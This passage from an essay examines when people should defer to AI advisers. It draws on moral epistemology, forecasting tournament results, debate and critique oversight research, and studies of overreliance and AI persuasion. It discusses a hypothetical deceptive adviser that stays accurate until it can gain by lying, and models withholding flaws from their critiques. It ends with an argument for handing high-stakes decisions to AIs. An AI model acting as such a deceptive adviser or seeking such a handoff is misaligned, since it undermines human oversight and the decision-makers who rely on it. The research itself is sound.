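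Benjamin Lange applies the dispute to AI in *Epistemic Deference to AI*. He thinks some AI systems can be epistemic authorities even if they have no beliefs, because authority depends on being in a much better position to get at the truth. But he rejects preemptionism about AI and argues that AI makes the usual objections to it stronger. No authority considers everything, and users are tempted to assume that a system with an impressive record has already taken their reasons into account. People who grow up trusting a bad authority find it hard to reassess it, especially when it is an AI system that also selects what they read and never shows hesitation or doubt. And a doctor who replaces her own reasoning with an unexplained verdict has no reasons left to work from.

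That last objection fits an image classifier better than the language models of 2026, which explain their answers at length. But their explanations may not reflect how they reached those answers. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) gives reason to think that models' written reasoning is a less dependable check than it used to be.

Lange lists four exceptions to accepting a proven system's output by default: the question is outside the area where people have validated the system; the system shows evidence of bias or repeated errors; a comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees; or the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider. For example, if a hospital has validated a scanner only on adults, a doctor should not defer to its reading of a child's lungs. Lange thinks few current systems meet the standard,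 though some for medical imaging come close.

Lange's rule is closer to preemptionism than he suggests. He says that the AI's output should be added to the user's own reasons instead of replacing them, but when none of the four exceptions applies, she defers whatever her own view of the question. The rule does require her to stay alert and informed enough to notice an exception, which is why Lange thinks preserving expertise and human control would help.

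A person advised by a superintelligence would have trouble recognising most of the exceptions to deference. Nobody can validate an adviser on something as new as an intelligence explosion, as Goldhaber worried, so people following the rule would withhold deference on the questions where they most want help. Repeated errors are a reason not to defer only if somebody notices them. A comparably reliable authority would have to be another superintelligence. The exception for information the system did not consider seems most likely to remain usable, because people may still know things that are not in any data, such as where the water comes in or what they themselves care about.

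### Deferring about right and wrong

Suppose a government asks a superintelligence how much legal protection to give a new kind of digital mind. The answer depends partly on facts, such as what these minds can do and whether anything hurts them. Even if everyone agreed on the facts, somebody would still have to decide how much these minds' interests count against those of people. Many philosophers who are happy to defer to a doctor think there is something wrong with taking anybody's word on a moral question like this.

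Sarah McGrath called this "pure moral deference" in *The Puzzle of Pure Moral Deference* (2009). The puzzle is why it seems odd, since if there are moral truths and some people know them better than others, asking one of those people should be as ordinary as asking a doctor. In *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011), she considered how hard it is to tell who the experts are. A person can check a forecaster's predictions against the weather, but to check a moral adviser's verdicts she has to use her own moral views, which are the ones she doubted when she went for advice. Moral claims may therefore never become what Goldman calls exoteric, meaning that a novice can check them.

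Alison Hills gives a different explanation in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009). In one of her examples, Eleanor has always enjoyed eating meat but realises it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking about them, she asks a friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it. Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong, but she does not understand why. She could not explain it to anyone else or work out whether the same reasons apply to oysters. Hills thinks this understanding matters because people need it to justify their conduct to others and to do the right thing for the right reasons. She has no objection to moral advice that helps people see the reasons for themselves, so her argument favours AI advisers that explain their answers over ones that only give verdicts.

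David Enoch replied to this kind of worry in *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014). He describes a man whose country goes to war every few years. Each time, the man supports the war at first and later concludes that it was unjust, while his friend sees this from the beginning. Enoch thinks the man should defer to his friend about the next war. If the man insists on making up his own mind, he exposes other people to a greater risk of being wronged for the satisfaction of working it out himself. Enoch accepts that a person who defers may be missing something valuable, but he doesn't think anyone should pursue it by putting other people at greater risk.

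This seems right about the friend, who also has something McGrath says is hard to get, a record of moral judgements that the man can check against his own later views. It is less clear that an AI adviser could establish such a record. The man changed his mind about each war as events unfolded, and the friend did not control what he learned. If a superintelligence had been his main source of news and argument in the meantime, he could have come to agree with it because of its influence, as with the Carlow board.

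Researchers could try to get around this by extending Finnveden's idea of training models only on old data. They might train a model on nothing written after 1750 and ask it whether slavery is wrong. If enough text survives to train a capable model, a good answer would be impressive. But it would show only that the model can reach conclusions people now accept, and the government wants to know about minds about which people have not yet reached conclusions.

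Enoch's argument also supports deferring to some answers more than others, because it rests on the risk of wronging somebody. If the adviser warns that a plan would mistreat the digital minds, and the government would lose little by dropping it, the government has a good reason to do so even if it doesn't understand why the plan would mistreat them. But if the adviser says that these minds do not matter and the government may treat them as it likes, deferring could increase the risk of wronging them.

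### What a forecasting record can establish

Forecasting gives AI advisers their best chance to build a record, because events settle the questions. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs tournaments that compare AI systems, which it calls bots, with ten professional forecasters whom it selected for their past results. On each question that both teams answer, the bots' score is

$$100 \times \ln\frac{p_{\text{bots}}}{p_{\text{pros}}}$$

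where each $p$ is the probability that a team gave to what actually happened. If the professionals said 60% and the bots 66%, the bots score about +9.5. If the bots said 54%, they score about −10.5. The logarithm punishes confident mistakes heavily, so if the bots had said 1%, they would score about −409.

The table below shows the bots' average scores. The last column converts each average into how much less probability the bots typically gave to the true outcome.

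| Season | Bots' average score | Shortfall in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 11% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 9% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 16% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | 18% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 1.2% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.3% |

In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) calls the latest gap far too small to confirm that the professionals were ahead. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot, down from nine in the spring.

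AI has also done well in the Metaculus Cup, an open contest on about fifty questions a season. People took the top two places in the spring, with an AI system third. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that by 20 August a bot led the summer contest and AI systems held half of the top ten places. AI systems finished first and second in September, AFP reported in "Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future" (October 2026). Before then, Scott Alexander had cautioned in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Astral Codex Ten) that every such contest involves a lot of luck.

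There is some dispute about how to read these results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* draws on a separate comparison, for which the institute last collected human forecasts in 2024. *Not So Fast*, published by Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, rejects the claim of parity. It cites a large lead for Metaculus's professionals, which the 2026 seasons no longer show. Its better point is that the Metaculus questions are all short-term. Typical spring questions were about how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter and what petrol would cost in April.

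It takes a lot of questions to tell two good forecasters apart. As an illustration, suppose a ministry wants to know whether one adviser's Brier score is really better than another's by 0.01, and that the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 0.1 from question to question. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, it needs

$$n = \left(\frac{(1.96 + 0.84) \times 0.1}{0.01}\right)^2 = 28^2 = 784$$

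resolved questions. The 1.96 comes from the limit on false alarms and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The real tournaments imply an even larger number. Metaculus gave a 95% confidence interval for the spring, from 4.87 points behind the professionals to 2.37 ahead, based on 99 questions. The width of that interval implies a standard deviation of about 18 points per question. Detecting a true gap of 1.25 points with the same reliability would then take around 1,700 questions, or about 17 such seasons.

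A ministry could collect 784 forecasts about inflation or exports, but collecting 784 comparable major decisions would take 196 years at four a year, and many of the decisions in a transition plan will come up only once. These decisions also can't be scored against what happened, as forecasts can. If a government signs a treaty and has ten peaceful years, nobody finds out what would have happened without the treaty, and people who agree about everything that happened may still disagree about whether it was worth the loss of independence. The ministry could break a decision into parts and score some of them, such as whether the other side will admit inspectors by June, but it could not score the judgement that combines the parts.

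An adviser that is accurate on average may still give bad advice on the subject that matters most. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions, in which collective forecasts generally matched how often events happened but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

A deceptive adviser would make this much worse. Goldman's eclipse example works because an astronomer who predicts one eclipse correctly probably used a method that will predict the next one correctly too. An AI system that wanted people to rely on it for one important decision would have good reason to be accurate until then. Its record on petrol prices would be evidence of its ability, but almost no evidence that it would be honest when it could gain more by lying.

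### When advisers agree

Someone who cannot wait for a track record might ask several advisers. If three are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, all three will be wrong $0.1^3 = 0.1\%$ of the time. They will all be right 72.9% of the time, so a unanimous answer to a yes-or-no question is wrong about once in 730 cases.

Now suppose the three share a flaw, perhaps from similar training data, that misleads all of them in 5% of cases. Each is still right 90% of the time overall, so testing them one by one would show no difference. But all three are now wrong together at least 5% of the time, and a unanimous answer is wrong nearly 6% of the time, over 40 times as often as before. Adding seven more advisers with the same flaw would not bring the rate below 5%.

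Goldman makes the point in general terms. Let $H$ be a claim, and let $X$ and $Y$ stand for two experts each believing it. The strength of their joint testimony is

$$\frac{P(X, Y \mid H)}{P(X, Y \mid \neg H)} = \frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \neg H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \neg H)}$$

The last fraction measures what $Y$ adds. It compares how likely $Y$ is to agree with $X$ when $X$ is right and when $X$ is wrong. If $X$ is a guru and $Y$ is a devoted follower, both probabilities are 1, so the fraction is 1 and $Y$ adds nothing. The fraction is also 1 if $Y$ agrees with $X$ 40% of the time whether or not $X$ is right.

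For a listener who starts at 50%, an endorsement of $H$ from one expert, $X$, with 90% accuracy raises the probability of $H$ to 90%. Agreement from a second, equally accurate and fully independent expert raises it to nearly 99%. If the second expert, $Y$, instead always agrees with $X$ when $X$ is right and catches half of $X$'s mistakes, $Y$'s agreement doubles the odds of $H$, which raises the probability from 90% to about 95%. So an adviser that starts from the others' work can still be useful if it would sometimes have objected when they were wrong.

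In *When experts disagree*, David Coady argues that Goldman's principle about non-independent experts is not true in general and that the formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. At least when people chose their guru because they had seen him get things right, the size of his following is some evidence that he is reliable. An AI adviser's popularity could be evidence in the same way, though weaker evidence if people choose it because it is cheap or agreeable.

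Forecasters who build bots already pay attention to whether models' errors are independent. According to Metaculus, the best open-source bot in the spring tournament combined several companies' models and included xAI's Grok because its errors correlated only weakly with the others'. Using more bots did not help by itself. Wilson found that a team of all 274 bots in the summer scored −12.08 against the professionals, compared with −0.26 for the ten best.

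Getting independent opinions from superintelligent advisers would take deliberate effort. Two copies of one model are close to being a guru and a follower who adopts the guru's opinions, and models from rival companies may still have learned from the same texts or from each other's output. A government could ask for advisers with different developers and training data, keep them from communicating, and include people who formed their opinions before hearing those of the AI systems. It could also measure the correlation between the advisers' errors on settled questions, but only where it can check the answers.

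### Work that is hard to check

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on easily verified tasks and on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, found something similar when it added tasks that call for judgement. Models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's researchers found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results are discouraging for anyone who hopes to consult AI soon about digital minds or the division of power, although such results can go out of date within months.

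In both evaluations, people could still tell that the work was poor. If reviewers began to accept the papers, it would be harder to tell whether the research had become good or its flaws had become too subtle for them to find, because the acceptance rate would look the same. Training on reviewers' approval could make undetected flaws more likely, which is Forethought's worry about conceptual research.

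### Debate and critique

One proposed remedy is for AI systems to find the flaws in each other's work. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei suggested that two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge. Each system has a reason to expose the other's errors, and together they narrow the argument to a point small enough for the judge to check. Irving and his colleagues hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If they are right, debate would make Goldman's evidence from arguments useful again, because the opponent would be as able as the speaker.

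*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested the idea with human debaters. Judges answered difficult questions about a text that only the debaters could read and quote. They were right 84% of the time after a debate, but only 74% of the time after hearing a single expert who argued for the wrong answer half the time. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used AI debaters on the same kind of task. Debate raised accuracy from 60% without help to 88% for human judges, and from 48% to 76% for weaker AI judges. Making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate, which suggests that the truth was easier to argue for.

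In these experiments the debaters' advantage was a text that the judge had not seen, and a quotation from it could settle a disagreement. A superintelligence would have a different advantage, which is that it could understand things the judge cannot. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) included tasks closer to that situation, such as mathematics and coding. Weaker AI judges again did better with a debate than with a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. But compared with judges who answered the question on their own, debate clearly helped only when there was a hidden text, and the results on other tasks were mixed.

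Critique is a simpler arrangement in which one model points out flaws and a person decides whether they are real. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI reported that people found about 50% more flaws in summaries when they had AI critiques. The paper also reported signs that models could recognise some flaws they left out of their critiques. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, also at OpenAI, trained a model to critique code. The model caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but it also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with the model caught about as many real bugs as the model did alone and reported fewer false ones.

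Those models are far weaker than today's, and newer ones may be better both at finding flaws and at defending them. Neither debate nor critique helps with an error that all the systems share, because no debater or critic will raise it. The researchers also had to use tasks where they could establish the right answer or recognise a real flaw, so that they could score the judges. The results are good evidence that AI can help people check work that somebody could have checked without it, given more time or expertise. It is much less certain that debate would lead a cabinet to the right answer about digital minds or a treaty, because the final disputed point might be a moral judgement, or a prediction about the next fifty years, that the judge is no better able to settle than the original question.

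## What people do with advice from machines

A radiologist who gets an AI system's reading of an X-ray is in a much easier position than a cabinet with a superintelligent adviser. She can look at the same X-ray and find out how often the system has been right, and other specialists can check her diagnosis. If anyone combines their own judgement with an AI's well, radiologists should, but experiments suggest that they often don't.

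### Radiologists with a better diagnostician

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked 227 professional radiologists to diagnose past cases from a pool of 324 patients. The radiologists always saw the patient's chest X-ray. Depending on the case, they also saw an AI system's probability for each condition, the patient's clinical history, both, or neither. The AI was trained on about 224,000 X-rays but no clinical histories. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers treated the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists as the right answer.

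By that standard, the AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions shrank the average gap between their estimates and the AI's by 18%, but did not make their estimates more accurate on average. Radiologists did better when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and worse when it was unsure, and these effects offset each other. Clinical histories, by contrast, cut the average error by 4%.

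Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how people update a probability:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = d\,H + b\,A$$

Here $p$ is the radiologist's final probability that the patient has the condition, $H$ is what she concluded from her own reading, and $A$ is the evidence in the AI's prediction, both on a logarithmic scale. An ideal reasoner would set $b$ and $d$ to 1 and include in $A$ only what the prediction adds to her own reading. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight and treated it as independent of their own readings, although both came from the same X-ray.

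An invented case shows how much the second mistake can matter. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the probability at 30%. The AI has picked up everything she noticed and a little more, and puts it at 40%. She should settle on 40%, because the AI's estimate already includes her evidence. If she treats the two readings as independent, she multiplies the starting odds of 1 to 9 by about 3.9 for her own reading and by 6 for the AI's, and ends at 72%. Even if she gives the AI's reading only half its proper weight, she ends at 51%. Either way, she concludes that the patient probably has the condition, although she and the AI each thought it unlikely, because she has counted the same evidence twice, much as if she had counted a guru's follower as a second expert.

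An ideal combination of the radiologist's and the AI's readings would have outperformed 86% of the radiologists. But given how radiologists actually use the AI's predictions, Agarwal and colleagues calculate that most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone. This AI was a 2019 image classifier that gave a number without reasons, and radiologists might do better with a system that can discuss the scan.

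*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 300 results from over 100 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by about 0.23 standard deviations. This is a demanding comparison, since a team can easily beat an unaided person and still do worse than the AI. Combinations did better than either alone when people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. If that pattern continues, human judgement would make a superintelligence's answers less accurate, at least where there is a right answer. Anyone who wants people involved would then need a reason other than accuracy, or a way to give people only the parts of the job that they do better.

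### A division of labour designed in advance

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Swedish trial that took the second approach. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to the usual reading by two radiologists or to a procedure in which AI first sorted the scans by risk. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, one radiologist read the low- and intermediate-risk scans and two read the high-risk scans, and the radiologists also saw the AI's findings.

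Screening found 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without. It correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer in both groups, and the AI procedure took less of the radiologists' time. Cancers appeared between screenings in 1.55 women per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without, according to HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026). That difference could be due to chance, but the results are good evidence that the AI procedure did not miss more of the dangerous cancers.

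With the sorting rule, nobody had to decide for each scan how much human attention the AI's opinion justified. This may explain why the result was so much better than in the X-ray experiment, though the trial cannot separate the benefit of sorting from that of the advice.

Advice without such a procedure had mixed effects in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*. Radiologists read 758 scans, half of them from women with cancer. AI support lowered the share of cancers they found from 81% to 75%, but raised the share of healthy women they correctly cleared from 67% to 86%. With AI they missed 39 cancers that they had found without it, and found 16 that they had missed without it. Whether this is an improvement depends on how bad a missed cancer is compared with a false alarm, and on how common cancer is, which is far less common in ordinary screening. The AI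 had in effect changed the balance between the two errors, and a hospital would presumably want to choose that balance deliberately.

### Accepting wrong answers

The radiologists in the X-ray experiment gave the AI too little weight, but people can also give it far too much. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people answer 10. Participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting one to others, with a short justification each time.

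In the first experiment, which had 359 participants, people with the chatbot consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they adopted its answer 80% of the time. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. The 80% figure overstates the chatbot's influence because some of these people would have made the same mistake without it, so the effect on accuracy is a better guide. The last two columns in the table include puzzles on which people had the chatbot but ignored it.

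| Share of puzzles solved | No AI | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, control group | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, with pay and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

In the first experiment, right answers from the chatbot raised accuracy by 25 points and wrong ones lowered it by 14. Accuracy averaged about 51% with a chatbot that was wrong half the time, compared with 46% without one. If people had behaved the same way with a less accurate chatbot, it would still have helped on average as long as it was right more than 36% of the time. So surrender can be sensible, as Shaw and Nave acknowledge. The effect on confidence is more worrying. People with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77 out of 100, compared with 65 for people without it, and those who happened to get more wrong answers from it were not reliably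 less confident.

In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, a 30-second time limit lowered accuracy but did not clearly change how well people told good advice from bad. In the third, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% in the control group. But they also became much better at solving puzzles alone, and wrong advice still lowered their accuracy by about 19 points from that level, compared with 12 in the control group. The accuracy figures without AI come from one puzzle per person, so the gap between 19 and 12 may be chance. Even so, there is no sign that pay and feedback made wrong advice less harmful.

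*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that people who learn the right answers adjust their reliance to an AI's accuracy after only a few exchanges. It notes that such feedback may be rare in real life, and slow for financial, dietary or career advice. Feedback on advice about a treaty might take decades.

Explanations have mostly made people more willing to agree with AI advice, so they are a weaker substitute for feedback than they seem. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations improved people's choices about when to follow advice by two to four percentage points. But when the AI was wrong, people overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which explanations increased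 reliance on right and wrong answers alike. Citations, and visible inconsistencies in the explanations of wrong answers, were associated with less overreliance. In another experiment, of 400 people, disclaimers and highlighted uncertainty sometimes reduced overreliance but generally failed to improve reliance overall, presumably because they also put people off good advice.

A citation gives the reader something to check, which a fluent explanation may not. Checking takes effort, and people rely less on wrong advice when checking it is more worthwhile, according to research summarised in *Is That Clear?* (2026). According to the same summary, measures that make people think harder can reduce overreliance, but people tend to like them less. A company that competes for users therefore has a reason to leave them out.

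### When the AI is trying to persuade

The chatbot in the puzzle experiments gave bad answers but did not argue for them. By contrast, in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) instructed 19 models to change people's minds on 707 political issues. Across three experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK rated their agreement with a position on a 100-point scale before and after a conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The most persuasive ordinary model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved opinion by about 12 points compared with a control group. A month after the first experiment, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

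Models were most persuasive when told to use information and evidence. They moved opinion by 10.6 points, against 8.3 for models simply told to be persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. But accuracy fell as persuasiveness rose. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to rely on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimate that the most persuasive combination of methods would move opinion by 16 points on average, and by more than 26 among people who disagreed at the start. About 30% of the claims in those conversations were inaccurate, roughly twice the usual share.

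False claims did not seem to persuade better than true ones. One model produced more false claims when told to make things up, but it was no more persuasive. The number of claims did matter, and a model that has to produce 20 or more factual claims in nine minutes may make more mistakes.

People who change their minds because of evidence are judging reasons, which is what taking advice involves. But the researchers assigned each model a side to argue, so participants heard the evidence for that side and nobody presented the other. The Carlow board, whose objections the system nearly always overcame, could be in the same position.

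Larger models were only slightly more persuasive. Training with ten times as much computing power predicted a gain of 1.6 points, less than half the 3.5-point gap between two versions of GPT-4o that differed in their later training. Participants recorded their opinions on a slider, and moving a slider is easier than changing a vote. They were also paid, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to have such dense political conversations in ordinary life.

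### What people ask Claude to decide

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations that people had chosen to have with Claude during a week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain were at Anthropic, so this is partly a company's study of its own product. They looked for three risks: that a user would come away with false beliefs, adopt moral judgements that were not their own, or act against their own values. They did not count deference as harmful in itself. Since a transcript seldom shows what the user did next, they mostly measured whether a conversation created the risk, not whether the harm occurred.

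Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might for example confirm a delusion, made up 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with a hundred million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. The other two kinds were rarer, though each occurred more than once in 10,000 conversations. Moderate cases were much more frequent in some areas. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of some kind, as did around 5% of those about health or about society and culture, but less than 1% of those about software.

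In most of these cases, users had asked Claude to tell them whether they were in the wrong or what to say to a partner, and they seldom argued with the answer. Some sent messages Claude had drafted and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk got a higher share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which the user had visibly come to believe something false. Conversations in which users had visibly acted against their own values got a lower share, probably because those users had noticed. Approval is therefore weak evidence that a conversation left someone better informed, and a developer that trained a model on such ratings might reinforce the problem. Sharma and colleagues also tested a model that Anthropic trains to predict which answers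 people prefer, and found that using it to select answers had little effect on how often risky ones were chosen.

The share of rated conversations that were risky rose during 2025. Claude may have changed, people may have become more willing to confide in it, or different people may have started leaving ratings. The study covers one product and looks at each conversation separately, so it cannot show whether anyone gradually let Claude make more of their decisions.

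### Habit and lost skill

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) uses hospital records to track how radiologists' reliance on AI changed as a hospital system introduced it to detect blood clots in the lungs. The records cover nearly 400 radiologists and more than 100,000 scans. At first, the radiologists rejected 30% of the cases the AI flagged, but by the second year they rejected 12%. Some still rejected about half, while others accepted nearly all.

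Rejections may have fallen because the radiologists learned that the flags were usually right, or because they stopped looking as hard. Counting approvals at Ashby, Brook and Carlow doesn't show which explanation is right. Each radiologist read nearly twice as many scans a month as before, and patient mortality did not change. That is reassuring, but mortality figures could miss a modest rise in diagnostic errors.

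Doctors who rely on AI might also get worse at working without it. Shaw and Nave cite a 2025 study of endoscopy by Budzyń and colleagues as evidence that this can happen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, counts colonoscopy, a form of endoscopy, among the tasks where the evidence that AI helps is strongest. Both findings can be true, because doctors may find more while using AI but less without it than they did before they started using it. To detect that loss, researchers have to test people without AI before and after they get used to it, preferably alongside others who never had it, because records of assisted work, like those on blood clots, don't show how people perform without AI.

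Losing some skills doesn't matter much. Sharma and colleagues give the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS. Losing the skills needed to notice bad advice matters more, and these may be hard to keep. An endoscopist at least gets daily practice and a count of what she finds, whereas a minister who stops forming her own view of treaties might never find out that her judgement has got worse.

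### What may hold for a superintelligence

The lessons most likely to carry over are those that depend on people's time and attention, such as the cost of checking. Suppose an adviser is wrong with probability $e$, following wrong advice costs $L$, and a check catches an error with probability $d$. The check is worth making if its cost $c$ satisfies

$$c < e \times d \times L$$

If an adviser is wrong 10% of the time, a check catches 80% of its errors, and each mistake costs £1,000, the check is worth up to £80. If the adviser is wrong only once in 1,000 times, but its errors are so subtle that a check catches 10% of them, the check is worth 10 pence. People would then have good reason to stop checking nearly all of its advice. But with £1 billion at stake, the same check would be worth £100,000, so a few decisions would still justify a great deal of effort. The calculation also assumes that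 the adviser is as reliable on big decisions as on small ones, which would be false if it were honest only until it could gain enough by deceiving people.

People's confidence and satisfaction will probably remain poor guides to the quality of advice, since both can rise when the advice is bad. The sizes of the effects are much less likely to carry over. The 80% figure for following wrong answers comes from individuals solving puzzles with little at stake. A cabinet with a large staff and several weeks might do better, or it might do worse because it would have no check as simple as adding up the prices of the bat and the ball. Persuasion is even harder to extrapolate. Hackenburg and colleagues mention theories that there is a hard limit to how far anyone can be persuaded, but their experiments did not test for one. Clinical histories helped the radiologists partly because the AI had never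 seen them, whereas a superintelligence might have read every file.

The usual measure of success would also become misleading when advisers are very accurate. Researchers call reliance appropriate when people follow right advice and reject wrong advice. Suppose an adviser is right 999 times in 1,000. The Brook board, which cannot follow the analysis, would score 99.9% if it approved everything. The Ashby board would score 99.0% if it caught every bad proposal but refused one good proposal in a hundred. Approving everything would therefore look better than judging each proposal. None of these studies tested whether the outcome would have changed if the participants had cared about different things.

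## The argument for handing the most important decisions to AI

If people often make a better adviser's answers worse, perhaps they should not keep the final say. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that AI systems should eventually make nearly all high-stakes decisions, once they are trustworthy and good enough at moral philosophy. He accepts that this would leave humans "disempowered in some sense".

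Matthew Adelstein, who blogs about ethics and animal welfare as Bentham's Bulldog, wrote the essay while he was a visiting scholar at Forethought. Forethought's newsletter published it in June 2026 as a "personal guest post", so it is not a statement of Forethought's position. Readers could easily think it is, because he told them he had worked on it as part of his Forethought job, and the newsletter's footer credits Forethought with creating it.

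### What the argument claims

The essay defends two separable claims, that people should hand off at all and that they should hand off to reflective AIs. A reflective AI considers moral arguments and changes its values when the arguments are good enough, instead of preserving the values of whoever built it. The case for both rests on three premises:

1. AI could become much better than people at making decisions, because it could be more virtuous, more intelligent and faster.
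2. Most of the value the future could contain depends on answering hard moral questions correctly.
3. If AI gave people correct but unwelcome answers to those questions, they would mostly ignore them.

Bentham's Bulldog concludes that if people made the decisions themselves after consulting AI, they would lose most of that value and be more likely to commit some enormous wrong.

The second premise is easiest to see in population ethics, the study of how good it is to create new lives. Totalists hold that the best population is the one with the most total welfare. Critical-level theorists hold that an extra life makes things better only if its welfare is above some threshold. Suppose the threshold is 10, and compare ten trillion lives with a welfare of 1 each with a billion lives at 100 each. The totalist values the first world at 10 trillion and the second at 0.1 trillion, so for the totalist,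 choosing the second would lose 99% of the possible value. The critical-level theorist subtracts 10 from the welfare of each life and gets −90 trillion for the first world and 0.09 trillion for the second, so on this view choosing the first would be a disaster.

Bentham's Bulldog sorts futures into three kinds. In an optimal world, decision-makers pursue the right values. In a compromise world, they pursue a bargain among reasonable values, perhaps through an imaginary parliament whose seats match the views people would hold after careful reflection. In an unguided world, as today, nobody aims at either. He guesses that a compromise world has less than a tenth of the value of an optimal one, and an unguided world less than a tenth of the value of a compromise one. He expects a well-executed handoff to AI to produce an optimal world if there are objective moral facts and a compromise world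 if not. He expects an unguided world if people stay in charge.

History offers some support for his view. Bentham's Bulldog argued in *The Case For Trying To Make Good Futures Better* (2026) that no past society came close to the best it could have been, and that it would be suspicious if the present one were the first to avoid grave moral error. His main examples of possible errors are the neglect of wild animal suffering and the future neglect of digital minds.

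He imagines several routes to a handoff. Governments might give political rights to digital minds, which could become so numerous that they made nearly all decisions. Rival factions might agree to let AI decide, each expecting it to side with them. People might also come to trust AI more as it helped them see their mistakes. For now, he wants developers to train models for good character and open-minded moral inquiry, and he is wary of measures that would make it harder for AI to make government decisions.

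### Six conditions, and the arithmetic behind them

The essay sets six conditions that AI systems should meet before they get most critical decisions:

- **Alignment:** there is strong evidence that they are not scheming, from their behaviour when they could have misbehaved or from inspecting their internal workings.
- **Philosophical aptitude:** they want to find moral truths, change their minds for good reasons, and sometimes hold views that people do not.
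- **No lock-in:** they do not try to make their current values permanent.
- **Coherence:** their preferences are stable and change only for good reasons.
- **Intelligence:** they are capable enough for the decisions in question, and vastly superior to people before they take over most of them.
- **Testing:** they have done well at lower-stakes work, such as running a company, and people have spent a period making high-stakes decisions mostly in consultation with them.

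He acknowledges that current models fall short. He thinks Claude is not coherent enough to be president, but suspects that if it were coherent enough, he would prefer its decisions to those of most presidents.

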